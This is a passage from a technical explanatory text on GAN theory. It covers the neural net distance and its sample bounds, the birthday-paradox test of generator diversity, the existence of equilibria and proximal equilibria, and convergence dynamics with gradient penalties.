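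Limiting the discriminator's steepness does not always preserve the gradient, because the output range matters too. If a critic must be 1-Lipschitz and also stay between 0 and 1, it can level off at both segments once they are more than 1 apart, and the gradient vanishes again. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues apply their penalty to the raw score before a sigmoid maps it into that range, which weakens the gradient at extreme scores without setting it to zero. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* avoids the problem without a penalty. Its discriminator scores the generator's output through a directional derivative, which is linear in that output and so cannot flatten out as the output changes. The paper shows that the generator's gradient then does not vanish even against an optimal discriminator.

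## What a discriminator of limited size fails to detect

A discriminator with a limited slope gives the generator a usable gradient, but only for differences between real and generated samples that change the discriminator's output. If every discriminator of the permitted size gives real and generated samples the same average score, the generator has reached the optimum of its objective and receives no further gradient, even though its samples may cover only a small part of the real distribution.

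### Neural net distance

Arora and colleagues use the name neural net distance for the largest difference that such a discriminator can find. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that a discriminator network can compute as its $p$ parameters vary. The distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \big| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[D(x)] \big|.$$

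The Wasserstein distance has the same form, with all 1-Lipschitz functions in place of $\mathcal{F}$. A smaller set of functions misses some differences. If the critic can only be a straight line of slope at most 1, the distance equals the gap between the two means. The distance between a normal distribution centred on 0 and a fair coin flip between −1 and 1 is therefore zero, because both have mean 0.

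A more general version covers other GAN losses by passing the discriminator's output through a concave function $\phi$:

$$d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi(D)] + \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\phi(1 - D)] \Big) - 2\phi(\tfrac12).$$

A discriminator that always outputs ½ scores $2\phi(\tfrac12)$ on any pair of distributions, so this distance is the best discriminator's score minus the score from guessing. Setting $\phi(t) = t$ gives the simpler formula. If $\phi$ is the logarithm and $D$ can be any function, the distance is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

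A weaker distance has the advantage that it can be estimated from far fewer samples. Arora and colleagues show the problem with stronger distances using a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that samples have length about 1 and any two lie about $\sqrt2$ apart. If the generator reproduces this distribution perfectly, the true Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance are both zero. But a set of $m$ real points and a set of $m$ generated points have no point in common, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets is $\log 2$, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance between them is almost certainly at least 1.1, unless $m$ grows exponentially with $d$.

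Adding a little noise to the points does not help, because the divergence stays within $1/m$ of its maximum unless the noise is nearly as large as the data (of order $1/\sqrt{\log m}$ against a data scale of 1). A generator that has memorised the $m$ training points produces the opposite error, because its Wasserstein distance to the training data is close to zero while its Wasserstein distance to the real distribution is above 1.

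### Why a limited set of images can pass as real

Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues shows that the neural net distance avoids both errors. Assume that $\phi$ takes values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and is $L_\phi$-Lipschitz, and that the discriminator's output is $L$-Lipschitz in its parameters, which lie in a ball of radius 1. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ be samples of $m$ points from $\mu$ and $\nu$. There is a constant $c$ such that, if

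$$m \ge \frac{c\, p\, \Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p / \epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$ the distance between the samples differs from the distance between the distributions by at most $\epsilon$. The logarithm in the original GAN loss has no lower limit, so the theorem does not cover it directly. It does cover the common variant $\log(\delta + (1-\delta)D)$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

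The proof reduces infinitely many discriminators to a finite list. It uses a finite set of parameter settings, called a net, chosen so that every permitted setting lies within $\epsilon/(8 L L_\phi)$ of one in the net. Replacing a discriminator with its nearest neighbour in the net then changes $\phi(D(x))$ by at most $\epsilon/8$ on any input. If each of the $p$ parameters needed $k$ values, the net would have $k^p$ members, and the logarithm of its size would be $p \log k$. The actual net is built similarly, and the logarithm of its size is of order $p \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)$.

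For a single discriminator in the net, the average over $m$ samples is a sample mean, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability that it is off by more than $\epsilon/4$ to $2e^{-a\epsilon^2 m/\Delta^2}$, for some constant $a$. Multiplying by the size of the net bounds the probability that any member is off by that much. The net's size is exponential in $p$ and the failure probability shrinks exponentially in $m$, so an $m$ roughly proportional to $p$ is enough. For a discriminator outside the net, the true average and the sample average each differ by at most $\epsilon/8$ from those of the nearest member. The total error is then at most $\epsilon/2$ for each distribution and $\epsilon$ for the distance.

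The bound still holds when the training data are reused. The part of the proof about real samples covers all discriminators at once and does not involve the generator, so it remains valid however the generator changes. The generated samples are drawn fresh at each training step. Arora and colleagues extend the guarantee to every step of a training run, provided the logarithm of the number of steps is at most $p$.

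The same argument implies Corollary 3.2, that a generator can come within $\epsilon$ of a perfect score by repeating only $m$ images sampled from the real distribution $\mu$. If $m$ meets the condition above, every discriminator in the class has almost the same average on this sample $\hat\mu$ as on the whole of $\mu$, so $d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}(\mu, \hat\mu) \le \epsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, $m$ is $p/\epsilon^2$, even if $\mu$ has exponentially many separate clusters.

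Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because the corollary already compares $\hat\mu$ with the true distribution. Even with unlimited data, the largest gap the discriminator could find would be at most $\epsilon$. Checking for memorised training images does not help either. Arora and Zhang (2017) point out in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* that the $m$ images can be draws from $\mu$ that are not in the training set.

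For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million. Halving $\epsilon$ to 0.05 raises it to 400 million. With both Lipschitz constants set to 1, the logarithm grows only from 16.1 to 16.8, so the full requirement rises by a factor of about 4.2. Doubling the number of parameters instead raises the requirement by a factor of about 2.1.

These figures also show the theorem's limits. A generator with 100 million different images would not look repetitive to anyone, and CelebA, a standard set of celebrity photographs, contains only about 200,000. The corollary gives a number of images that is enough to pass, but a far smaller number could also be enough. It also proves only that a repetitive near-optimal generator exists, not that training finds one.

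### What a larger class costs

Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ can only raise the distance, so a larger class detects at least as much. But the number of samples in Theorem 3.1 grows with $p$. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, describe this as a dilemma in which powerful discriminators overfit and weak ones miss a lack of variety.

They credit earlier work by Zhang and colleagues with two results on this trade-off. One is that, under a mild condition on the class, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This is compatible with Corollary 3.2, where the distance is small but need not be zero. The other links the distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ have densities, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the function $\log\mu(x) - \log\nu(x)$, then using that function as the discriminator gives

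$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\Big] = \text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) + \text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \mu).$$

A class that only approximates this function gives the same bound minus a small error. The discriminator therefore doesn't have to represent every function, as long as it can represent the right one for each generator it may face.

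*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives a more recent account of GAN error. It measures the trained generator against a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$ of smooth functions, which may be richer than the discriminator class. If the generator exactly minimises the distance on the training samples, its error is at most

$$2\,\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{F}) + \inf_{G} d_{\mathcal{F}}(\hat p_{\text{data}}, p_g) + \min\{d_{\mathcal{F}}(p_{\text{data}}, \hat p_{\text{data}}),\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(p_{\text{data}}, \hat p_{\text{data}})\} + 2\, d_{\mathcal{F} \circ \mathcal{G}}(p_z, \hat p_z).$$

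Here $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{F})$ is the worst error in approximating a benchmark function by a discriminator, and it shrinks as the discriminator class grows. The infimum is the generator's own approximation error. The minimum is the error from having only $n$ real samples, and the last term is the error from using a finite number of noise samples. ($\mathcal{F} \circ \mathcal{G}$ contains every discriminator applied to every generator.)

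The minimum in the bound makes the dilemma less severe. A larger discriminator class raises $d_{\mathcal{F}}(p_{\text{data}}, \hat p_{\text{data}})$, but the bound's term for sampling the real data never exceeds $d_{\mathcal{H}}(p_{\text{data}}, \hat p_{\text{data}})$, which does not depend on the discriminator. The noise term does grow with the class, but more noise samples can reduce it, and generating them takes only computation.

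With suitably large networks and a Lipschitz constraint on the discriminator, the expected error falls as $n^{-\beta/d}$ or $n^{-1/2}$, whichever is slower, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the benchmark functions. (When $2\beta = d$ there is an extra logarithmic factor.) No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. To reach it, the discriminator's width times its depth has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, and the number of noise samples has to grow faster than $n^2$. The review also describes a version that limits the size of the discriminator's weights instead of their number. With this version, the network can be made wider without worsening the rate, at least when the objective uses exact averages over the noise.

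The rate is optimal but extremely slow for images. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so with $\beta = 1$, halving the bound takes $2^{3072}$ times as much data. If real images lie near a set of 20 dimensions, the factor falls to about a million (ignoring a logarithmic factor). Halving the error in Theorem 3.1 takes only about four times as much data, but that theorem is much weaker because it covers only the differences that $\mathcal{F}$ can detect.

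### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang tested whether real GANs lack variety by estimating how many different images a generator can produce. They used the birthday paradox, which says that among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%. Suppose a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability. A batch of $s$ images contains about $s^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$, so duplicates become likely once $s$ is near $\sqrt{N}$.

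For each batch, a computer picks the 20 or so most similar pairs and a person checks them for duplicates. After repeating this for several batches, the tester finds the batch size at which duplicates appear half the time and squares it to estimate $N$. If all images are equally likely, this overestimates $N$ by about 40%. The computer may also miss some duplicates, which would raise the estimate further.

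A duplicate here means two images that a person would judge nearly the same, since a generator with continuous output almost never repeats an image exactly. The test works poorly on blurry or noisy samples, where similarity is hard to judge. It can also mislead when some images are much more common than others. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other outputs never repeated. Arora and Zhang accept this, but argue that such unevenness is itself a failure of GAN training.

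On CelebA, batches of about 400 faces from a DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half the time, and batches of 640 did so 90% of the time. This suggests about 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. A version that mixed three generators did no better. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces, although its discriminator was roughly the same size as the DCGAN's. The duplicates were visibly different from the closest training images, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

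Results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between categories. For a Stacked GAN, which generated the most realistic CIFAR-10 images at the time, 50 samples were enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500. Squaring these sample sizes gives estimates from 2,500 to 250,000 images, compared with 6,000 real images in each category. Discriminator size can't explain this hundredfold difference, because it was the same for every category.

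Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator directly. They trained DCGANs with five-layer discriminators whose base width ranged from 16 to 128 channels in steps of 16, and kept the other settings fixed. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the largest discriminator was about 64 times the size of the smallest. The estimated number of different images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off.

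The near-linear growth matches the dependence on $p$ in Corollary 3.2, but it is weak evidence that the corollary explains the growth, since a larger discriminator might also make the samples more varied by giving the generator a better gradient during training. Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude and suggest that the plateau may come from widening the network without making it deeper.

### A small discriminator matched to its generator

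The repetitive generator in Corollary 3.2 produces a finite list of images. Many generators cannot do this, whatever their parameters. For example, if a generator can produce only Gaussian distributions with some minimum spread, a discriminator only has to tell such Gaussians apart and does not need to detect finite lists.

Bai and colleagues use this observation to address the dilemma. They say that a discriminator class has restricted approximability if, for every distribution the generator can produce, the distance $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is small exactly when the Wasserstein distance $W$ is small. This need not hold for other distributions. A class with this property can be small enough to need few samples and still detect missing categories.

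For Gaussians, discriminators with a single neuron are enough. Each computes $\max(0, v \cdot x + b)$, where $v$ is a direction of length at most 1 and $b$ is a bounded offset. The average of this function depends on the mean and variance of the data along $v$, and knowing these in every direction determines a Gaussian completely. Bai and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\, W(\mu, \nu) \lesssim d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) \le W(\mu, \nu),$$

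where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest standard deviations allowed. In 100 dimensions, with equal standard deviations, the discriminator detects at least about a tenth of the Wasserstein distance. It has only 101 parameters.

They also consider invertible neural-network generators, where each image comes from exactly one noise vector. The density of a generated image depends on the density of that noise vector and on how much the network stretches space around it. A network with as many layers as the generator can invert it, and two more layers are enough to compute $\log\mu(x) - \log\nu(x)$ for any two such generators. By the inequality above, $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is at least the sum of the two KL divergences. For these generators, that sum is at least a constant times $W^2$.

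After training on $n$ samples, the Wasserstein distance to the real distribution is then at most of order

$$\Big(\epsilon_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{d^4 \log n}{\delta^4 n}}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the distance remaining on the training data and $\delta$ is now the smallest standard deviation of the noise. If training leaves no distance at all, halving this bound takes about 16 times as much data, whatever the dimension. The real distribution may have exponentially many clusters, and a generator that reaches a small distance must reproduce most of them.

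This result needs strong assumptions. Some generator in the class must match the real data exactly, and the weight matrices must be square, with limits on their norms and the norms of their inverses. Some restriction is unavoidable, because unrestricted networks could probably generate pseudorandom outputs, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory, together with earlier experiments on invertible GANs, suggests that real images do not come from an invertible network.

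A second theorem is closer to practice because it lets the generator's input noise have fewer dimensions than the image. KL divergences are then usually infinite, as in the examples with low-dimensional manifolds, so Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both distributions and make the choice of the best amount part of the distance. The new distance is again small only if $W$ is small, and a number of samples polynomial in the dimension is enough. But the upper bound on the distance is loose, since it grows as $W^{1/6}$.

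Small experiments suggest that ordinary discriminators may have a similar property. Bai and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on points along a circle and a spiral, using standard networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The neural net distance, which they measured with a separate discriminator trained from scratch, rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance. These curves lie in two dimensions, where the Wasserstein distance is easy to measure, so the result may not extend to photographs.

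They conjecture that GANs lack variety mainly because training stops short of a good solution, and that the size of the discriminator matters less. If a generator had exploited the gap in Corollary 3.2, a new discriminator of the same size could not tell its samples from real data. But Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators that separated DCGAN samples from real images perfectly, so the generator's training had left a difference that the discriminator class could detect.

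### Larger discriminators in recent GANs

Newer GANs use much larger networks. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) builds both the generator and the discriminator from transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The system, GAT, works on compressed versions of ImageNet pictures. After 20 passes through the data, the smallest model had an FID of 15.27 and the largest, with both networks enlarged, had 4.02 (lower is better). Enlarging either network alone also helped, but enlarging the discriminator helped considerably more. Hyun and colleagues argue that the generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback, so a better discriminator removes the main bottleneck.

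Enlarging the models with all other settings unchanged often made training diverge. The cause they propose is that wider networks change too much at each step. Consider a layer with $C$ input channels $x$ and one output. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g x$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and this moves the output by $-\eta g \|x\|^2$. Normalisation keeps each channel near unit size, so $\|x\|^2$ is about $C$ and the change grows in proportion to $\eta C$. To keep it constant, they set

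$$\eta = \eta_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{base}}}{C},$$

where $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is the rate chosen for a model with $C_{\text{base}}$ channels. Doubling the channels therefore halves the learning rate. When they swapped the rates of two models, the larger one diverged and the smaller one learned slowly. A fixed learning rate may also have contributed to the plateau in 2017, since Arora and Zhang did not adjust it as they widened their discriminator.

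Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) provide a better-controlled test of discriminator size in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, which introduces a related model called CAT. They replaced the discriminator with a larger one and kept the training setup and the 261-million-parameter generator fixed. After 12 passes through ImageNet, FID was 4.28 with the larger discriminator, 16% lower than the 5.11 with the original. This is a single comparison early in training, and they describe their study of discriminator size as limited. Because FID combines realism and variety in one number, the drop does not show whether the samples became more varied.

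Their best result, an FID of 1.56 after 60 passes, came from CAT, which paired a discriminator of 96 million parameters with a generator of 960 million. The largest GAT model, with a discriminator of 467 million parameters and a generator of 602 million, reached 2.18 in the same number of passes. CAT shows that a generator can produce good samples when trained with a discriminator a tenth its size. The comparison with GAT does not isolate the effect of size, however, because CAT also changed how the discriminator evaluates images at different resolutions and added a loss to keep the generator's intermediate outputs consistent.

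Some improvements in GAT came without changing the discriminator's size. The largest model's recall, which estimates how much of the real data's variety its samples cover, rose from 0.527 to 0.572 between 40 and 60 passes through the data. This fits Bai and colleagues' conjecture that incomplete training limits variety. Hyun and colleagues found that FID improved substantially when they trained the discriminator's internal features to resemble those of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on other images.

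## Whether GAN training has an equilibrium and reaches it

GAN training can fail to converge for two reasons. The game may have no equilibrium, in which case at least one player can always gain by changing its strategy. Or it may have an equilibrium that gradient steps never reach.

### Enough generators to defeat every discriminator

Arora and colleagues first let the generator play a mixed strategy, which means it picks one of many networks at random for each sample. The payoff is the discriminator's score from the general form of the neural net distance, $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\phi(D)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\phi(1 - D)]$, where $\phi$ is concave. Their Theorem 4.1, which is von Neumann's minimax theorem, guarantees a value $V$ and a mixed strategy for each player. No discriminator can raise the average payoff above $V$ against the generator's strategy, and no generator can lower it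 below $V$ against the discriminator's.

These strategies may need infinitely many networks. Theorem 4.2 needs only finitely many generators, under the following assumptions:

- $\phi$ stays between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and is $L_\phi$-Lipschitz.
- The outputs of both networks are $L$-Lipschitz in their parameters and $L'$-Lipschitz in their inputs.
- For any point, some generator in the class places its samples as close to that point as desired.

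For a discriminator with $p$ parameters, there are then

$$T = \frac{C \Delta^2 p \log(L L' L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

generators ($C$ is a constant) that form an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs ½. The generator player picks among the $T$ networks with equal probability, and neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy.

The proof first shows that $V = 2\phi(\tfrac12)$. A discriminator that always outputs ½ gives the objective this value against any generator, so $V$ is at least $2\phi(\tfrac12)$. For the upper bound, the generator can draw a real sample $x$ and use a network whose outputs all lie very close to $x$. This mixture nearly reproduces the data, so if the discriminator's output changes slowly with its input, the objective is nearly what it would be for a perfect copy. That value is the average of $\phi(D)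 + \phi(1 - D)$, which is at most $2\phi(\tfrac12)$ because $\phi$ is concave.

The next step is to draw $T$ networks at random from an optimal mixture. Together they do almost as well as the full mixture against every discriminator, by the argument behind Theorem 3.1 applied to sampled networks instead of sampled images.

Theorem 4.3 combines the mixture's $T$ generators into a single network. An extra Gaussian input $h_0$ selects which generator produces the output. Cut points divide the range of $h_0$ into $T$ intervals of equal probability, and a small two-layer network outputs $x_i = 1$ for the interval that contains $h_0$ and 0 for the others. All $T$ generators process the remaining noise. Before the final ReLU of generator $i$, the network adds a large multiple of $-(1 - x_i)$, which forces that generator's output to zero unless $x_i = 1$. A last layer sums the outputs. Two generators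 can be partly active when $h_0$ is near a cut point, but the construction can make the regions where this happens as narrow as needed.

If the original networks have $k \ge 2$ layers, $p$ parameters and a ReLU output, the combined generator has $k + 1$ layers and on the order of $\Delta^2 p^2 \log(L L' L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ parameters. This generator and the constant discriminator form an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

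With a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires about 100 million generators, or $10^{14}$ parameters in total, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. Each generator may produce essentially one image. The equilibrium can therefore be the repetitive generator of Corollary 3.2, whose lack of variety the neural net distance is too weak to detect.

Arora and colleagues also tried a practical version, MIX+GAN, with at most five generators and five discriminators because GPU memory was limited. It learns the probability of using each network along with the networks themselves. Some of these probabilities tended to shrink towards zero, so the training objective includes a term that keeps them from becoming too unequal.

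The Inception Score uses a pretrained classifier to reward recognisable and varied images. On CIFAR-10, mixing five DCGANs raised the score from 7.16 to 7.72. A single DCGAN five times larger reached only 7.34, even after a search over 27 training settings. For a Wasserstein GAN, mixing raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04. These 2017 results suggest that the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain from mixing, but five networks are far too few to test the theorem. Another GAN had already scored 8.59 without mixing.

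### Games without an equilibrium

A generator that reproduces the data exactly forms a Nash equilibrium with a constant discriminator in all the standard GANs. Farnia and Ozdaglar study the case where no permitted generator can do this. They consider this case normal because regularisation restricts the generator, and because a generator that reproduced the training set exactly would only have memorised it.

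Their Theorem 1 concerns Gaussian data with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The generator is linear, $G(z) = Wz + u$, with standard Gaussian noise $z$ and a matrix $W$ that may not stretch any direction by a factor of more than 1, so the generated samples are always too concentrated. The theorem shows that the original GAN game has no Nash equilibrium if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. The same is true in one dimension for the Wasserstein GAN, and in any dimension for a variant that uses squared distances.

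In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, let $\sigma = 2$ and $G(z) = wz + u$ with $|w| \le 1$. The generator closest to the data has $w = 1$ and $u = 0$. Its optimal critic is $D(x) = |x|$, since real samples tend to lie farther from zero than generated ones, and the payoff is $2\,\mathbb{E}|z| - \mathbb{E}|z| \approx 0.80$. If this critic stays fixed, the generator can raise its scores by shifting all its samples to one side, and at $u = 3$ the payoff falls to about −1.4. An equilibrium would have to pair the closest generator with its optimal critic, so this game has none.

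Reversing the restriction restores the equilibrium. If the data have $\sigma < 1$ and the generator must have $|w| \ge 1$, the optimal critic is $-|x|$. Against this critic, a generator centred on zero with $|w| = 1$ gets the highest average score the restriction allows. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove a general version for the Wasserstein GAN and the squared-distance variant, so an equilibrium can exist even when no generator matches the data.

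Mixing also restores an equilibrium in the example with $\sigma = 2$. If the generator keeps $w = 1$ and draws its shift $u$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, its samples have variance 4, like the data. This mixture and a constant critic form an equilibrium. The two theorems are compatible because only one allows mixtures.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained networks. They trained three types of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA for 200,000 generator updates, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, this further training could not have lowered the generator's objective, but the objective fell quickly in all six cases and the images lost all their quality. These GANs had been producing good images at points that were not even local Nash equilibria, though this does not prove that their games have none.

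### Solutions for a generator that moves first

A frozen discriminator is an unrealistic opponent, because in training it would react to the generator's move. Farnia and Ozdaglar define a new objective that allows a limited reaction:

$$V_\lambda^{\text{prox}}(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D} \; V(G, \tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a modified objective, in which the discriminator may change from $D$ to $\tilde D$ in response to the generator. The change incurs a penalty that grows with its size and is weighted by $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0$, the discriminator can react without penalty, and the proximal equilibria are the Stackelberg solutions of the original game. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the discriminator can no longer react, and they become the Nash equilibria. Because the definition covers both, *On Characterizing GAN Convergence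 Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) treats it as a general notion of GAN convergence.

Farnia and Ozdaglar measure a change of discriminator by averaging the squared difference in slope over the real data. In the example with $\sigma = 2$, a critic facing the shifted generator could switch from $|x|$ to $-x$, which would raise the payoff to 3 for a penalty of only $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, shifting to $u = 3$ would therefore raise the generator's payoff from 0.80 to at least 2.9. Since the generator minimizes this payoff, it does not benefit from the shift.

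When they repeated the freezing test with this objective and $\lambda = 0.1$, its value changed little and the images kept their quality. Training on the proximal objective also raised Inception Scores on CIFAR-10, for example from 5.12 to 5.72 for a GAN with spectral normalisation. But proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator update, compared with 5 in ordinary training, and the extra steps may account for some of the gain.

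Proximal equilibria are global, in that they compare a generator with every alternative. Gradient training compares only nearby points, and for this Jin and colleagues proposed local minimax points. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point of $f$, which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, if

- $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*, y)$, and
- for every sufficiently small radius $r$, $x^*$ is a local minimum of $\max_{\|y - y^*\| \le r} f(x, y)$.

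Here $x^*$ only has to be a local minimum when the maximiser chooses the best $y$ near $y^*$ for each nearby $x$, whereas a local Nash equilibrium would require $x^*$ to be a local minimum with $y^*$ held fixed.

Jiang and Chen (2022), in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, give the example $f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, with both variables between −1 and 1. The point $(0, 0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium, because if $y$ stays at 0, the minimiser can lower $f$ from 0 to −0.01 by moving to $x = 0.1$. But the maximiser's best reply to $x = 0.1$ is $y = 0.25$, which raises $f$ to 0.0525. For any small $x$, the best reply gives $f = 5.25x^2$, so the minimiser does best to stay at 0 and $(0, 0)$ is a local minimax point.

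Jiang and Chen show that a game on bounded sets can lack even this weaker kind of solution, a local minimax point, although it always has a Stackelberg solution.

### Circling an equilibrium

The simplest GAN that misses an existing equilibrium has one parameter for each player. All the real data lie at 0, the generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the critic is $D(x) = -\psi x$. The Wasserstein objective is then $D(0) - D(\theta)$, or

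$$f(\theta, \psi) = \theta\psi.$$

The generator chooses $\theta$ to minimise the payoff, and the critic chooses $\psi$ to maximise it. The pair $(0, 0)$ is a Nash equilibrium because if either parameter is 0, the payoff is 0 whatever the other player chooses.

The slope of $f$ is $\psi$ in the direction of $\theta$ and $\theta$ in the direction of $\psi$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new values are

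$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\psi, \qquad \psi' = \psi + \eta\theta.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at each step. After 100 steps it is about 1.64 times the starting distance. A smaller step slows this outward spiral but cannot reverse it.

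If the players take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it. The 2018 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* describes the same stable cycles for the Dirac-GAN, a nearly identical game that Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*

Updating the critic more often does not stop the cycling. With $k$ critic updates before each generator update, one round of training multiplies $(\theta, \psi)$ by a matrix with determinant 1. As long as $k\eta^2 < 4$, both eigenvalues have absolute value 1, so the pair keeps circling. At $\eta = 0.1$, this condition holds for every $k$ up to 399. Mescheder and colleagues prove more generally that Wasserstein GANs with a finite number of critic updates per generator update do not always converge.

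A critic that plays an exact best response behaves differently, provided its slope cannot exceed 1. It chooses $\psi = 1$ when $\theta$ is positive and $\psi = -1$ when $\theta$ is negative, so the generator minimises $|\theta|$. The generator moves 0.1 closer to the data at each step and then stays within 0.1 of it. The 399 gradient updates have no slope limit. Without one, no best response exists in this game, because the critic can always do better by becoming steeper.

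Training can also be unstable because the game has no equilibrium. Zhu, Jiao and Tse (2019), in *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied a GAN that performs principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They proved that alternating gradient descent is not locally stable on this game and traced the problem to a gap between $\min_G \max_D V$ and $\max_D \min_G V$. They then redesigned the game to remove the gap without changing the minimax value, and proved that alternating gradient descent is globally stable on the new version. However, a zero gap doesn't guarantee stability, since gradient steps still fail to converge on $\theta\psi$, which has no gap.

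### What a gradient penalty changes

A zero-centred gradient penalty makes the discriminator pay for any slope at the data. The version known as $R_1$ subtracts

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

from the discriminator's objective. In the one-parameter game the critic's slope is $-\psi$, so the critic now maximises $\theta\psi - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. The generator's update stays the same, and the critic's becomes

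$$\psi' = \psi + \eta(\theta - \gamma\psi).$$

Each step now pulls $\psi$ back towards 0. For $\gamma$ below 2, both eigenvalues of the update have size $\sqrt{1 - \eta\gamma + \eta^2}$, which is less than 1 when $\gamma > \eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the size is about 0.954. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, the distance from the equilibrium after 100 simultaneous steps is 0.008, compared with 1.64 without the penalty. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, the players still spiral outwards.

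The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, but it changes how the generator approaches it. The critic's best response is now $\psi = \theta/\gamma$, so the generator's gradient shrinks smoothly to zero as $\theta$ does. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the general intuition that, once generated and real samples have the same distribution, any remaining slope in the critic at those samples pushes the generator away again and makes it oscillate.

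The penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues has this defect because it pulls the critic's slope towards 1. If the slope is still 1 when $\theta = 0$, the critic moves the generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that Wasserstein GANs with this penalty do not always converge, again for a finite number of critic updates.

For zero-centred penalties they prove local convergence, even when the real and generated samples lie on low-dimensional manifolds. Training therefore reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. Proofs of this kind use the eigenvalues of the players' combined gradient field at the equilibrium. In the one-parameter game, these are $\pm i$ without the penalty, which means pure rotation. With the penalty, their real part is $-\gamma/2$ (for $\gamma$ below 2), so the rotation dies out. The proof does not cover a network that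 starts from random parameters far from any equilibrium.

### An optimal discriminator against one that takes gradient steps

*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) proves that one small GAN converges from almost any starting point. The real data follow an equal mixture of two normal distributions on a line, both with variance 1, and the generator produces mixtures of the same form, so it only has to learn the two means. The discriminator outputs 1 on two intervals and 0 elsewhere. The difference between the densities of two such mixtures changes sign at most three times, so two intervals are enough for an optimal discriminator to measure the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set.

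Li and colleagues compared training in which the discriminator jumps to its global optimum before every generator step with training in which the discriminator and generator both take gradient steps.

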